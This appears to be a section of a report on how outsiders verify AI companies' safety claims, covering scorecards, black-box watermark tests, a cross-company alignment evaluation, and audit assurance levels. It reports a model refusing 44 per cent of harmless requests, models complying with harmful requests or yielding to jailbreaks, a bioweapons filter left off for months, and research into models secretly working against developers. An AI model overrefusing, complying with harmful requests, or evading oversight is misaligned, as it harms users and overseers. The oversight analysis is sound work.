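The index is most useful for showing how a company's policies have changed, because the institute compares successive versions of the same document. In its first framework, published in 2024, Google DeepMind said it "would" put development on hold in certain circumstances. In the second version, it said its response "may involve" doing so, and in the third it dropped the commitment. In its latest framework, Meta replaced an instruction to stop at its highest danger level with one to "Develop with Mitigations". An outsider can be certain of these changes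 because they are changes in the wording of public documents.

The index also covers companies that make accusations, as OpenAI did about other labs' guardrails in national security work. Under its indicator for military use, the Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military applications between 2024 and 2026. A reader of OpenAI's accusation would want to know that OpenAI had loosened a restriction of its own. This doesn't refute the accusation, because a ban on a type of customer is different from a technical safeguard.

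### How a survey answer becomes evidence

Public documents left many questions open, so on 20 April 2026 the institute sent the companies a survey of 35 questions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered the survey for the previous edition. Many of the questions offer prewritten answers with room for comments. The institute's staff add the replies to the sheets that the reviewers grade from, and publish the replies in an appendix.

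One indicator covers whether a company signed the Seoul pledge and published the safety framework that it requires. For Anthropic, the staff wrote that the framework was published and "substantially implemented", meaning that most of its policies, processes and technical safeguards were fully operational, "as according to the company survey response". The evidence given that these safeguards were running, and not just announced, is Anthropic's own reply. Meta's entry has the same explanation, word for word, but without the note that it came from a survey. A reader who saw only Meta's entry could easily take it for the institute's own finding.

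The entry for xAI suggests that an assessment can depend on whether the company answers the survey. In the winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute recorded xAI's framework as "substantially implemented", again citing the survey. In the summer 2026 edition, after xAI didn't reply, the entry changed to "implementation is in progress". Both editions refer to the same xAI framework, dated 20 August 2025. The institute doesn't explain the change, and xAI may not have altered any safeguards in between.

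Z.ai's entries are also hard to reconcile. In the winter edition, the sheet on the Seoul pledge listed Z.ai's framework as published, with implementation in progress. In another sheet from that edition, the Future of Life Institute reported that it could find no public framework for Z.ai. The summer edition lists the framework as unpublished in both places.

A survey can also make a company's answer look more detailed than it was. The institute found no public plan from Z.ai for monitoring its own staff's use of its models. It then listed safeguards that Z.ai had reported in the survey, including keeping logs for at least 30 days, analysing all internal use for abnormal activity, and live monitoring with automatic editing of suspicious outputs. The wording comes from the institute's list of answer options, from which Z.ai had chosen four. The reviewers gave Z.ai an F for existential safety,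 the domain that includes this indicator. Even so, the institute lists "internal-deployment threat mitigation" among Z.ai's strengths.

Answers that make a company look bad deserve more trust, because it has little reason to invent them. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers finished their safety tests only after many OpenAI teams were already using the model. It also said it had no written rule requiring it to notify any authority if a model exceeded OpenAI's limit for unacceptable risk. The reviewers criticised OpenAI for the late testing. Admissions like these are the best argument for sending a survey, but a company that expects honest answers to lower its grade has a reason not to answer the next one.

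The institute acknowledges that it "cannot independently verify individual company claims" and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which weakens its favourable evidence. A survey reply that the institute publishes would pass a public-evidence test because anyone can read it, but it is no better as proof than a sentence on the company's blog.

### Products instead of companies

Company scorecards can hide differences between products. B's app and its cloud partner's copy of the model are deployed separately, but a single entry for "B" covers both. Staufer and colleagues therefore made an inventory of products, covering 30 AI agents, which are systems that can carry out tasks such as browsing websites or running code with limited human involvement. It lists OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and its Atlas browser separately.

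The researchers started with 95 candidates, which they found mostly with the help of language models. To qualify, a product had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills and capable of general tasks. It also needed either a large public following or a valuable or prominent developer. They recorded 45 facts about each of the 30 products they chose, as of 31 December 2025, or 1,350 fields in all. To apply the same standard to every developer, each specialist covered one group of fields for all the products. A second person reviewed each entry, and the team resolved 37 discrepancies by discussion. They also archived the web pages they cited, so a company can't remove the evidence by editing its site.

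In an inventory of 30 AI agents, researchers found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. This included 135 of the 240 safety fields (56 per cent) but only about 8 per cent of the others. Only four of the agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself.

The inventory separates cases that a score of 0 would lump together. "None found" means that the researchers found no public information, "None" means that they confirmed the feature was absent, and "Not applicable" means that the question didn't fit the product. Wang and colleagues gave a 0 in the first two cases and sometimes a 1 in the third, as with the companies that made no audio or images. Keeping "None found" separate from "None" at least stops readers from mistaking a failed search for confirmation that a feature is absent.

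The inventory has two limits as a way to check claims about a rival. Staufer and colleagues didn't test how the agents behave, though they did open accounts and try demonstrations where they could. They also recorded only the agent's features, not those of the underlying model. Nearly all of the 30 agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. If one of those companies filters dangerous requests at the model level, the filter may protect an agent whose safety fields are all empty. The 56 per cent therefore measures how little developers publish about their agents, and probably overstates how many lack protection.

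Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) assesses how well 13 organisations inform the public about the effects of their models after release. The nonprofit reviewed more than 150 documents for evidence of four practices: sharing information about usage, supporting research on effects on society, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback. A company's performance on these practices doesn't show how many safeguards it has. The report's summary compares a group of leaders with the rest of the field, so readers can't use it to settle a dispute about a particular company. The summary also describes the rest of the field's progress on usage information inconsistently, as both "limited" and "moderate".

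### What the choice of list does

OpenAI came first in one scorecard and Anthropic in the other. This may be partly because the second scorecard used evidence collected 17 months later, from more kinds of sources. But the choice of questions can change the ranking even when the evidence is the same.

One of the eight commitments that Wang and colleagues scored was to help address society's greatest challenges, by supporting research on problems such as climate change and cancer, training students and workers, and helping citizens understand AI. These are good causes, but they aren't safeguards. OpenAI met two of this commitment's three indicators and Anthropic met none. Without that commitment, Anthropic has 24 of 27 indicators and OpenAI has 23, so Anthropic comes first instead of OpenAI.

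The ranking also depends on how the scores are added up. Google leads Microsoft by 76.7 per cent to 73.3 if every indicator counts equally, but Microsoft leads by 74 per cent to 72 if every commitment counts equally, however many indicators it has. OpenAI led Anthropic by a single indicator in the original ranking, and the two scorers had initially disagreed on 117 pairs, about seven per company.

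Researchers also leave out questions that the public record can't answer. The Future of Life Institute doesn't grade companies on how much they invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. Wang and colleagues scored companies on weight protection, and most got zero. Neither approach shows which companies protect their weights well. A company that spent heavily on this in secret would gain nothing on either scorecard, and publishing a new policy document would do more for its score.

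A company can't prove that it has more safeguards than a rival by quoting a total. It would have to show that it stays ahead under any reasonable list of safeguards and any reasonable weighting. The gap between Apple's 13 per cent and OpenAI's 83 per cent is probably wide enough for that, but the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is not. Individual entries are more useful. A reader checking a claim that B "has" a filter can read the quotation in the entry for that filter and ignore the rest of the list.

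### Promises that are easy to keep

Another problem with scoring promises is that a company can meet a vague one with little effort. All 16 companies met the White House commitment to join or set up a forum for sharing safety information, because all had joined a consortium run by a US government institute. Meta got credit for protecting children because it had partnered with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues credited any constructive step, even where a company's other conduct contradicted it, to treat all the companies alike. They doubt whether promises this general mean anything.

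More specific promises were harder to meet. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed an indicator that required a company's safety testing to cover every area of risk the White House had listed, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves.

The researchers' rules can also make it hard for a company to get credit for a vague promise, because the score depends heavily on how the researchers interpret it. Only Google and Inflection got credit for empowering their trust and safety teams, because the rule required evidence of resources or authority. With a looser rule, many more companies would probably have passed.

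Wang and colleagues did reject some claims that companies had made about themselves. Meta argued that it had kept its promise to share information with other companies and governments by publishing material about its models. It got no credit, because Wang and colleagues required sharing beyond public disclosure. Salesforce, a business software company, cited its programme of rewards for people who report security flaws. It also got no credit, because it hadn't specified that the programme covered its AI systems. A fixed rule was useful here, because both companies had judged themselves generously.

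### Whether to track promises at all

Zach Stein-Perlman has argued that checking whether companies keep their safety promises is overrated. He was replying to a suggestion that someone keep a public list of companies that go back on their safety commitments, to discourage them from doing so. He doesn't object to scorecards in general, since he ran AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that evaluated how leading AI companies try to prevent catastrophes.

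He thought that a list like this could lead companies to promise less, or to promise only things that nobody could check. A company that makes several concrete promises and breaks some of them is usually better than one that never promises anything, but only the first would appear on the list.

The other person suggested a table with three colours, for companies that never promised a measure, companies that promised it, and companies that have it, so that a promise would count as better than nothing. Stein-Perlman agreed that this was an improvement, but he thought it would soon run into the same difficulty, because nearly all of the commitments are too weak or vague, no two companies word theirs the same way, and it is easy for a company to talk about the future. He worried less that companies would plainly break their policies than that they would comply with weak policies and still be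 unsafe. He thought it would be better to ask how well a company is doing on safety itself.

The results from Wang and colleagues support much of this. Their score measures how well a company's publications match a particular three-page text. A company could earn several points by belonging to a consortium, having a partnership, or having no product to which the promise applied. A company with a high score could still lack the safeguard that matters most in a given dispute.

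However, researchers can choose indicators that don't depend on companies' promises. In its risk assessment domain, the Future of Life Institute grades the tests that companies have run on their current models, not what they say they will do. Staufer and colleagues record a product's features whether or not anyone promised them. Stein-Perlman's objection applies to choosing questions based on promises, which neither of these inventories does.

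Scoring promises is a good way to find out where they are vague and can be improved. Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment include a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also recommend tailoring commitments to a company's business and requiring public reporting, for instance a report six months after signing. The White House's 2024 commitments against AI-generated sexual abuse images already give Meta and Microsoft separate duties that reflect the platforms they run. Anthropic has a web page that lists its commitments beside the actions it has taken on each. The page is Anthropic's own account, but it saves critics much of the searching and makes missing actions easier to spot.

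New laws also require companies to report what they have already done. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the law, the report must cover the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps the company took to follow its own framework. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. These reports should be better evidence than a promise, since they describe something that has happened and a company could break the law by publishing a false one.

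Finally, some promises matter because other companies act on them. OpenAI has promised to announce any use of its rival clause and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. If nobody tracked that promise, OpenAI could use the clause without announcing it and no one would notice. The promise to announce is easy to check from the public record, because announcements are public. The promise about safeguards is much harder to check, because it depends on how well two sets of safeguards work, and the companies write most of the documents that describe them.

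## The view that the deployed product must be tested

Companies write most of the documents that scorecards rely on, so some researchers test the products instead. They use ordinary accounts to find out what customers get, which may differ from what a company intended when it published its safety framework.

A tester doesn't have to trust the company or ask its permission, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat the test. Testing can also reveal safeguards the company never announced. But it works only for safeguards that affect what users receive, and works best when the effect is distinctive. A watermark, a hidden mark in AI output that software can detect, should be easier to recognise than a safeguard that refuses requests, because a refusal can have several causes.

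Watermarks guard against deception by helping people identify fake images and machine-written text. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that about 190 organisations had by then signed a voluntary code on how to do this. OpenAI signed, but in mid-August it was still holding off on watermarking ChatGPT's text because of concerns about false positives and competition, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's New AI Watermark Arrives as EU Fines for Non-Compliance Reach €15M* (2026). The code accepts other kinds of marking, so OpenAI may not have broken any promise. Still, nobody could have told from the list of signatories whether ChatGPT's text had a watermark.

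### Fifty image generators

In the broadest test of this kind, *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 AI image generators more than a year before the EU rule took effect. They searched Google for "AI image generation" and selected ten organisations that offered free tools built on their own models. They added the top 15 other results from Google and the top 15 from Apple's App Store. The last ten came from Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and included the five most downloaded image models that visitors could try on the page and five popular apps.

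They generated at least two images with each product on its standard settings. One prompt was "A PhD student" and the other asked for a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a product refused the second prompt, they asked it for a fake photograph of a flood in Maastricht.

They then looked for machine-readable marks and for labels that a person could see in the image itself. A machine-readable mark could be a watermark in the pixels or a note in the metadata, the descriptive information stored with an image file. To find these marks, they ran every image through a metadata reader, the two watermark detectors they could find, and the checking tool for C2PA, an industry standard for signed records of a file's origin. They also read each product's documentation and any public code.

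| Type of product | Products | Machine-readable mark | Of these, only on some images | Visible label, automatic | Visible label, optional or free version only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own model | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Another company's model, disclosed | 15 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sold under own brand, model undisclosed | 15 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
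| Total | 50 | 19 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The headline figure is 38 per cent, which includes products that marked only some of their images. Only 28 per cent marked all of them. Eight per cent added a visible label automatically, or 18 per cent if optional labels count. Six of the 19 products that marked images relied on ordinary metadata alone, which is easy to lose. These figures describe what companies did before the law applied to them, so they don't measure compliance.

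The results by type of product are more useful for checking a claim about a rival. Stability AI's own tool, DreamStudio, put an invisible watermark in its images, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found none when they ran the company's models on Hugging Face. The claim that Stability AI watermarks its images was therefore true for DreamStudio but not for the models on Hugging Face.

In their tests, Rijsbosch and colleagues also found invisible watermarks in the images of eight products, and six of the providers hadn't disclosed them. A public-evidence test would have given those six a zero for watermarking, even though their images were watermarked.

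They could still have missed others. An invisible watermark can usually be found only with its own detector, and not every company releases that detector. Meta, for example, says that it watermarks its images but hasn't shared its detector. Some products had no download button, so saving the image another way may have removed its metadata. On the other hand, the scoring rule let a product count as marked if its documentation said it was, so some ticks may not have been based on a detected mark.

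The study's results also apply only to the products on its list, which ranked highly in a search and so weren't a random sample of the market. One of them, Leonardo.Ai, appears twice because it offered both its own model and another company's. Nobody seems to have repeated the survey since the law took effect, although Rijsbosch and colleagues published their tool. Products already on the market in August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking their output, according to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026). Repeating the survey now would measure compliance with the law.

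### Testing text without the key

A text watermark has to be in the choice of words, because text has no pixels or metadata in which to hide a mark. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often several tokens would do equally well. The watermarking software combines a secret key with the last few tokens to decide which candidates to favour slightly. Someone with the key can count the favoured tokens in a long passage and judge whether the model wrote it.

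A competitor doesn't have the key to a rival's watermark, but may be able to detect a side effect of the watermark in the model's answers. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) describes three statistical tests that need only those answers, one for each of the main families of watermark at the time.

The first test looks for a bias that depends on the preceding tokens. The tester asks the model to complete a sentence such as "I bought 333" with a random word from a list of four fruits, and collects 100 answers for each of the 90 combinations of ten openings ("I bought", "I ate" and so on) and nine digits. The digit should make little difference to the fruit unless there is a watermark, which might make the model avoid plums after a particular digit, whatever the opening was.

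To measure this, the tester flags each combination in which the most popular fruit is unusually common or unusually rare for that opening. For each digit *d*, let *c(d)* be the number of openings flagged as common or the number flagged as rare, whichever is larger. The test statistic is

*S* = max *c(d)* − min *c(d)*.

If the digit 3 makes plums rare after all ten openings and the digit 7 has no effect, *S* is 10, the highest possible value. The tester then shuffles the 90 results 10,000 times and counts how often the shuffled results give an *S* at least as large as the original. If that almost never happens, the model probably has a watermark.

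The second test checks for repetition. In this family, the software draws on a fixed list of secret random numbers and starts at a random place on it for each answer. A list with *k* starting points allows at most *k* different answers to the same prompt, and *n* requests should produce about *k*(1 − (1 − 1/*k*)ⁿ) different answers. An unmarked model asked 1,000 times to begin a story will normally write 1,000 different openings, while a model using a list with 256 starting points would write only about 251.

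The third test is for watermarks that the software doesn't apply when the same few tokens have come up recently. The tester asks the model to pick one of two fruits, 75 times when the watermark should be off and 75 times when it should be on, and checks whether the proportion of each fruit differs.

Gloaguen and colleagues tried the tests on seven open models to which they had added watermarks themselves. In their main results, each test detected the family of watermarks it was meant for and did not flag the other families or unmarked models. They estimated the cost at less than $3 for the first test and less than 30 cents for each of the others. They then tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro and found no watermark in any of them. The lowest of the nine p-values was 0.135, and the threshold for detection was 0.05.

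The researchers rightly concluded only that they couldn't establish a watermark, since one from a fourth family could have escaped all three tests. They also reached the models through programming interfaces, whereas Google introduced its text watermark that year in Gemini's consumer products, so no result from the interface could have settled a claim about the app.

### The same test on a model with a watermark

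In 2024, none of the three companies had said that the tested models were watermarked, so nobody could tell whether the tests had missed anything. A better trial became possible in August 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new models would watermark all the text they generated. The watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, the method Google uses.

In September, Desyatirikov ran the first of the three tests on one of these models, Claude Fable 5.1 (*Watermark Claims Under Test*, 2026). None of ten versions of the test detected a watermark, although the same test easily found SynthID-Text in an open model at similar sample sizes. A competitor relying on the published method could have accused Anthropic of lacking a safeguard that Anthropic says was running.

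Desyatirikov found one possible reason by experimenting on the open model. SynthID-Text leaves a token unmarked if the few tokens before it have already appeared together. Google's public version checks only the model's own output for these repeats, and Desyatirikov changed it to check the user's prompt too. Because the test prompt contains the digits, the fruit that follows them was then always unmarked. *S* fell from 9 to 1, the same as for a model with no watermark, even though the watermark was still active in other text. The experiment shows how the test can miss a watermark, but not that Anthropic's software works this way.

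Desyatirikov then redesigned the test so that the model had to write out the digits itself. With Fable, the share of answers naming the model's favourite fruit varied by 57 percentage points depending on the last digit. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic listed as unmarked at the time, it varied by 7 and 12 points. But Fable refused 44 per cent of these harmless requests and refused some digits more than twice as often as others, which could have distorted the result. Under rules fixed before the test, Desyatirikov had to call it inconclusive. An open model with no watermark later showed a variation of 59 points, so a large variation alone is weak evidence of a watermark.

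The best evidence came in November, when Desyatirikov sent the same prompts to Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 again after Anthropic had added them to its list of marked models. Sonnet 5's variation had risen from 12 points to 47, with no refusals, and the digits now affected it in much the same way as they affected Fable. Two newer models, marked since launch, showed a similar pattern. A natural bias toward certain digits can't easily explain why Sonnet 5 changed, unless Anthropic altered something else about the model between the tests. Haiku 4.5 showed no comparable change, and Desyatirikov couldn't explain why.

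### Who can run the detector

A checker with access to the company's own detector could avoid most of this work. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* described its text detector in December 2026 as in private preview, open to groups including regulators, journalists, independent researchers and some business customers, but does not mention competitors. Google's detector for Gemini gives outsiders only a yes or no, without a score, according to *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025), so a checker can't tell a near miss from a clear absence.

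Even a good detector misses a lot of short text. Nemecek and colleagues added the SynthID-Text watermark to two open models and set the detector to wrongly flag 1 per cent of unwatermarked passages. It caught 39 per cent of watermarked passages at 200 tokens and 56 to 59 per cent at 400 tokens. On computer code, where the model has fewer acceptable choices, it did little better than guessing. A checker who runs one paragraph through the detector and finds no watermark has therefore learned very little about whether the product watermarks its text.

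Anthropic's page is still a good example of a claim outsiders can test. It lists each model separately, shows whether the watermark covers Anthropic's own products and its cloud partners, and identifies older models whose text may lack the mark at some settings. A tester can try to refute any line of that table. If company B published the same details about its filter, the gap at its cloud partner would be obvious.

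### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly available models. They published the results on 27 August.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini by having a version of Claude play a user in more than a thousand long conversations with each model, then using Claude again to score the results (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 went along with clearly harmful requests, including for help with drugs and planning attacks, more often than the researchers expected. OpenAI's o3 often did as well as Anthropic's best models or better, but it lost that advantage in a second series of tests in which the automated tester chose its own approach.

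OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions meant to tempt models into making up facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time.

Both companies relaxed some of the safety filters outside their models so that the filters wouldn't interfere with the tests. They also used the programming interfaces instead of the consumer products, which can have extra instructions and filters. The results therefore describe how the companies had trained the models to behave, but don't show whether the filters worked. Bowman and colleagues say that safeguards they didn't test may block many of the harmful uses they found.

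Testing a model without its filter can reverse a comparison between companies. Suppose Company B's model refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests because of its training, and B's filter stops 36 of the other 40. Company A has no filter, but its model refuses 80. With B's filter switched off, a tester would see 40 harmful answers from B and 20 from A, and would conclude that A was safer, even though B's customers would get only 4.

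Neither company presented its results as an exact comparison. OpenAI's jailbreak and instruction tests included conversations that its staff had developed against its own models, whose weaknesses might have differed from Claude's. Anthropic used software built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with its tools in about 6 per cent of conversations. OpenAI released GPT-5 before the results came out, so they did not cover its newest model.

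The exercise did establish one fact about deployed safeguards, that both companies had filters on their APIs in the summer of 2025, since they relaxed those filters for the tests. This came from the companies' cooperation, not from the test results.

### The UK institute's five steps

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* (2025) sets out a procedure in which a developer first states its requirements, then lists the safeguards it plans to use to meet them. For example, Company B might require that a novice using its app or programming interface be unable to get practical help with a biological weapon, and list its filter and its model's training as the safeguards.

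The third step is to collect evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. This may include attempts by skilled testers to defeat them, results on fixed sets of requests, and automated attacks. The AI Security Institute recommends that outsiders either gather some of this evidence or review the developer's. The developer should also plan regular reassessments. Finally, the developer decides whether all this justifies the claim that the requirements are met, shares its reasoning with outside reviewers, and ideally publishes a version without sensitive details.

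*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) extends the procedure with a sample argument that safeguards keep the risk from an AI assistant below a chosen level. It starts from the premise that the results of large-scale attack exercises are hard to connect to real decisions.

A competitor testing from outside can do part of the third step and repeat it later, but can't do the rest alone. Unless B has published its requirements, the competitor can't tell whether a filter that stops 97 of 100 requests has passed, so people who favour testing still need the documents.

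### What outside tests miss

It is often hard to tell which safeguard caused a result. When Fable refused to write out a number and name a fruit, Desyatirikov suspected a filter but couldn't see what had triggered it, and the refusals came back without any text. Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 didn't refuse any of the same requests. Someone checking whether Fable had a filter against biological misuse could easily count refusals like these as evidence for it. The company could find out whether that filter caused them by running the same requests with it on and off, but outsiders can't.

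Results also depend on who is testing, where and when. Of the nine image generators with visible labels, five let users remove them, in some cases by paying, so a tester with a free account and one with a subscription could honestly disagree. Rijsbosch and colleagues included only products that were free to try in Europe, and a company may behave differently where the law is different. Sonnet 5 gave different results in September and November under the same name. A useful test report should state the product, type of account, country, settings and date.

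Other safeguards leave no trace in the product. Anthropic says its watermark can't identify a particular user. Some customers suspect it can, and Nemecek and colleagues explain why no outside experiment could settle this. If Anthropic gave every customer a different secret key, it could trace a text by checking which key matched, and the text would look no different from text marked with a shared key. Only someone with access to Anthropic's systems could check how it manages its keys.

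The same is true of locks on model files, limits on what staff can do, and monitoring that records suspicious requests without blocking them. In some cases, a tester can't reach the product either. OpenAI complained that other labs had weakened their guardrails for national security work, and an outsider can't open an account on a classified system.

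## The view that only inspection from inside can settle it

Company B's server logs would show whether its filter or the model's training stopped a request, and whether the filter blocked dangerous requests or only recorded them. The deployment settings would show that the cloud partner's copy runs without the filter. Outsiders have to guess at these facts, so some researchers hold that nobody should treat a claim about safeguards as settled until an independent examiner has inspected the company from inside.

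Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case for this view. They expect outside evidence to become less useful as AI improves. Developers may keep their most dangerous systems for internal use, or give selected customers versions with fewer guardrails, and tests of the public product can't detect either. Developers also have good reason to publish less, because details about a filter can help attackers get past it. If some secrecy is justified, somebody the public trusts has to inspect what is kept secret, as financial auditors inspect a company's accounts.

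### What an auditor would examine

The proposed audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models and data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. In each area, auditors would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

Auditors would have to look at the whole company, because an accurate finding about one part of it can mislead. An auditor could confirm that the filter works in B's chat app and still miss a research model that B's staff use without one. B could loosen the filter's settings a week after the audit without changing the model. The filter might classify every message correctly but miss an attacker who splits a task into harmless-looking steps and gives them to an AI agent one at a time. Even if B secured its programming interface, it might protect the model weights so poorly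 that a thief could take them and run the model without the filter.

To avoid these mistakes, auditors would need versions of the model with the safeguards switched off, incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and interviews with staff. At the higher levels they would also need records of how B uses its computing power, which could reveal a model that B had not mentioned. To protect this material, Brundage and colleagues borrow methods from other industries. Auditors could work on B's premises or on monitored devices, with only a few of them allowed to see the most sensitive items, as happens when one company inspects another before a merger. B shouldn't be able to watch the auditors' tests, since it could then train its model to pass them.

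### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit justifies.

At level 1, limited assurance, auditors spend a few weeks or months on one system. They can turn its filters on and off to find out which safeguard stopped a request. They might write about B: "In three weeks of testing, we found no way for a novice to get practical help with a pathogen through the programming interface." They would still take B's word for most of what they hadn't tested, including how the model runs elsewhere.

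At level 2, moderate assurance, auditors work for at least several months, rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, and interview staff in several departments. They might write: "We repeated B's tests, obtained the same results, and confirmed that customers of the app and the programming interface get the version we tested." They would have a good chance of learning about the cloud partner's copy, because an engineer could tell them or they could find the decision in B's records. They could still miss a problem that B was deliberately hiding or that was in a system they hadn't sampled.

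Level 3, high assurance, gives auditors several years, continuous monitoring and the authority to examine anything in the company. They could then make a finding that covers every route to the model, such as "The filter screened all traffic on every deployment surface this year, except at the cloud partner until 9 September." B could still fool them by tampering with the monitoring equipment, but that would take great skill.

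At level 4, very high assurance, auditors assume that B may be trying to cheat. Several independent teams make unannounced visits and check the hardware. They could state that no significant copy of the model ran without the filter, even if B had tried to hide one. Brundage and colleagues intend this level for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

| Level | Length | Rough cost | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
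|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| 2, moderate | At least several months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are loose estimates, and the dates for the upper levels assumed that serious investment would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Level 1 is probably enough to check the claim that B has a filter in its chat app. A competitor that wants to relax its own safeguards because B lacks one should want at least level 2.

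### Whether a control worked all year

Accountants and security auditors distinguish between a control that is well designed and one that has worked over time. In the United States, a firm that handles other companies' data can commission a Type 1 report, in which the auditor gives an opinion on whether the firm's controls were suitably designed on a given date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked throughout a period, often six months or a year.

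For a Type 1 report on B, the auditor would read the rule that all traffic must pass through the filter and check the settings on 1 June. For a Type 2 report, the auditor would also pick dates from the whole period, check the records for each, and ask who approved any change to the filter and what happened when it crashed. If the filter was off on one day in ten, a random sample of 25 days would include at least one of those days about 93 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.93). But if the filter was always off on a surface that the auditor left out, checking more days would not reveal this.

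Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that its filters against biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. According to the Russian-language article *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 50,000 vetted contractors and 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for Anthropic's own staff had turned off the blocking and the logging. Anthropic later had one of its models search the raw transcripts, and the model flagged 1,197 as suspicious. Anthropic found no clear malicious use, but acknowledged that the discovery of the gap made it more likely that other unknown problems existed. It also reassessed its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*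 (2026).

Outsiders could hardly have found this gap, which supports the case for inspection. But Anthropic's own staff missed it for eleven months, and an auditor who sampled the filter's logs would have missed it too, because the unfiltered traffic wasn't in them. To find it, an auditor would have had to compare the number of requests the model answered with the number the filter screened. Accountants routinely compare separate records of the same transactions this way.

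Auditors also distinguish reasonable assurance from limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, an auditor collects enough evidence to state a positive opinion, such as "the filter operated effectively from January to June". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and states only that they found nothing to suggest otherwise. An annual audit of a company's accounts gives reasonable assurance, while a review of its quarterly figures usually gives limited assurance. Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion for level 1 takes the limited form ("we found no evidence that…"), and they accept that some professions wouldn't call such work an audit. An auditor can report "no evidence of a gap" after a thorough search or a quick look, so a reader needs to know how much the auditor examined.

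### Who is inside now

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can challenge these publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

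The evaluators can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. The limit on customer data protects privacy, but it would also make a filter harder to check. An evaluator at B under the same terms could read the filter's code and test results, but might not be able to read the customer messages the filter had blocked or let through.

Anthropic reserves this access for the highest of three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report, is in the lowest tier. The outside evaluator with the most relevant expertise on Anthropic's bioweapons filter therefore has the least freedom to publish, though Anthropic has said it may widen SecureBio's rights after the review.

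ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the agreements OpenAI announced in November with four "embedded assessors". Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will assess alignment (whether a model does as its developers intend) and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of one kind of training. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models in training. These first assessments cover models in training and internal use, so none would settle a dispute about the filters on OpenAI's public products.

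OpenAI's terms are also tighter than Anthropic's. Six Apollo researchers will spend four months at the company, and OpenAI decides which employees they may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The blogger thezvi quotes Apollo's account of the publishing rules in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

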